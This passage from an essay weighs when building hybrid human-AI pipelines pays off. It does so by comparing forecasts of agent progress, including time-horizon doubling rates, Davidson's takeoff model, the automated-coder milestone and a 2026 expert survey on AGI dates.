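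| Time for the horizon to double | Agent catches up after | Net gain, elaborate pipeline | Net gain, simple pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | −$250,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 months | 9 months | −$150,000 | $350,000 |
| 7 months | 15 months | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| 12 months | 26 months | $700,000 | $1,200,000 |

If progress is fast, Aschenbrenner's argument holds for the elaborate pipeline, because the company finishes it only about a month before the agent becomes good enough. But the simple pipeline pays for itself in a month, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A hybrid system's short life is therefore a reason to build it cheaply, but not necessarily a reason to wait for an agent.

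In practice, companies will switch to an agent some time after it matches their hybrid system. Some teams in 2025 were already putting off moving to newer models. An organisation may also need months of trials before it trusts an agent, especially where mistakes are rare and serious.

The calculation is less reliable than its neat numbers suggest, because it assumes a constant failure rate and agents tend to keep failing the same tasks. If the important mistakes come from unusual trial reports, several doublings of the average horizon might hardly reduce them.

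The nine-month estimate also treats METR's mostly software tasks as a proxy for other work, but AI could improve faster or more slowly at other tasks, such as extracting trial results. METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models reliably, so nobody can be confident that these models are still improving at the same rate. Nine months is a plausible order of magnitude for tasks like METR's, but a poor forecast for any particular profession.

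### How forecasters treat partial automation

Some forecasts describe the hybrid stage more directly by estimating how much work AI can do. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives a median estimate of about three years between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. "Readily" means firms could profitably automate the task after less than a year of engineering and changes to their workflows.

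In the model, people move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. If every task is essential and AI does half of them almost for free, twice as many people are available for the other half, so output can roughly double. Automated research also speeds up AI progress, which helps explain why AI takes over the later tasks so quickly.

Davidson's three years is short compared with Narayanan and Kapoor's decades, but it refers to what AI could do with modest adaptation, while their figure includes the time organisations take to change. His model also treats each task as either automatable or not, so it can't easily represent a task that AI does and a person spends a quarter of the original time checking.

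The AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, uses a milestone called the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier than his previous estimate, and Lifland's as mid-2030. The dates moved earlier partly because the time horizon seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

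This definition does not require a company to remove its engineers. A company that would choose AI over its engineers may still get better results from having both. In chess, a human and a program together played better than a program alone for years after programs overtook human players. The milestone could therefore arrive during a hybrid stage.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI when it surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

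The gap of about 20 years between these dates and Kokotajlo's is partly due to disagreement about progress and partly due to very different questions. AI could replace most programmers in 2028 and still be worse than the best negotiators or therapists in 2045. By then, most of the economy might run on agents with no human steps, yet it would still count as pre-AGI under the institute's definition.

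Aschenbrenner defines AGI as an AI system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which would put much of the hybrid stage after AGI. His definition also depends on what AI could do, whether or not companies let it. If AI can do every part of a radiologist's job but the law still requires a radiologist to sign each report, the hospital is running a hybrid system after AGI.

Whether the forecast that hybrid systems will do most useful work "before AGI" comes true depends on how AGI is defined. Under a demanding definition, it almost certainly will, because the period before AGI is long enough to include both hybrid systems and the agents that replace them. A more useful forecast would give the share of a specific kind of work in which people will still do or check some steps on a specific date.
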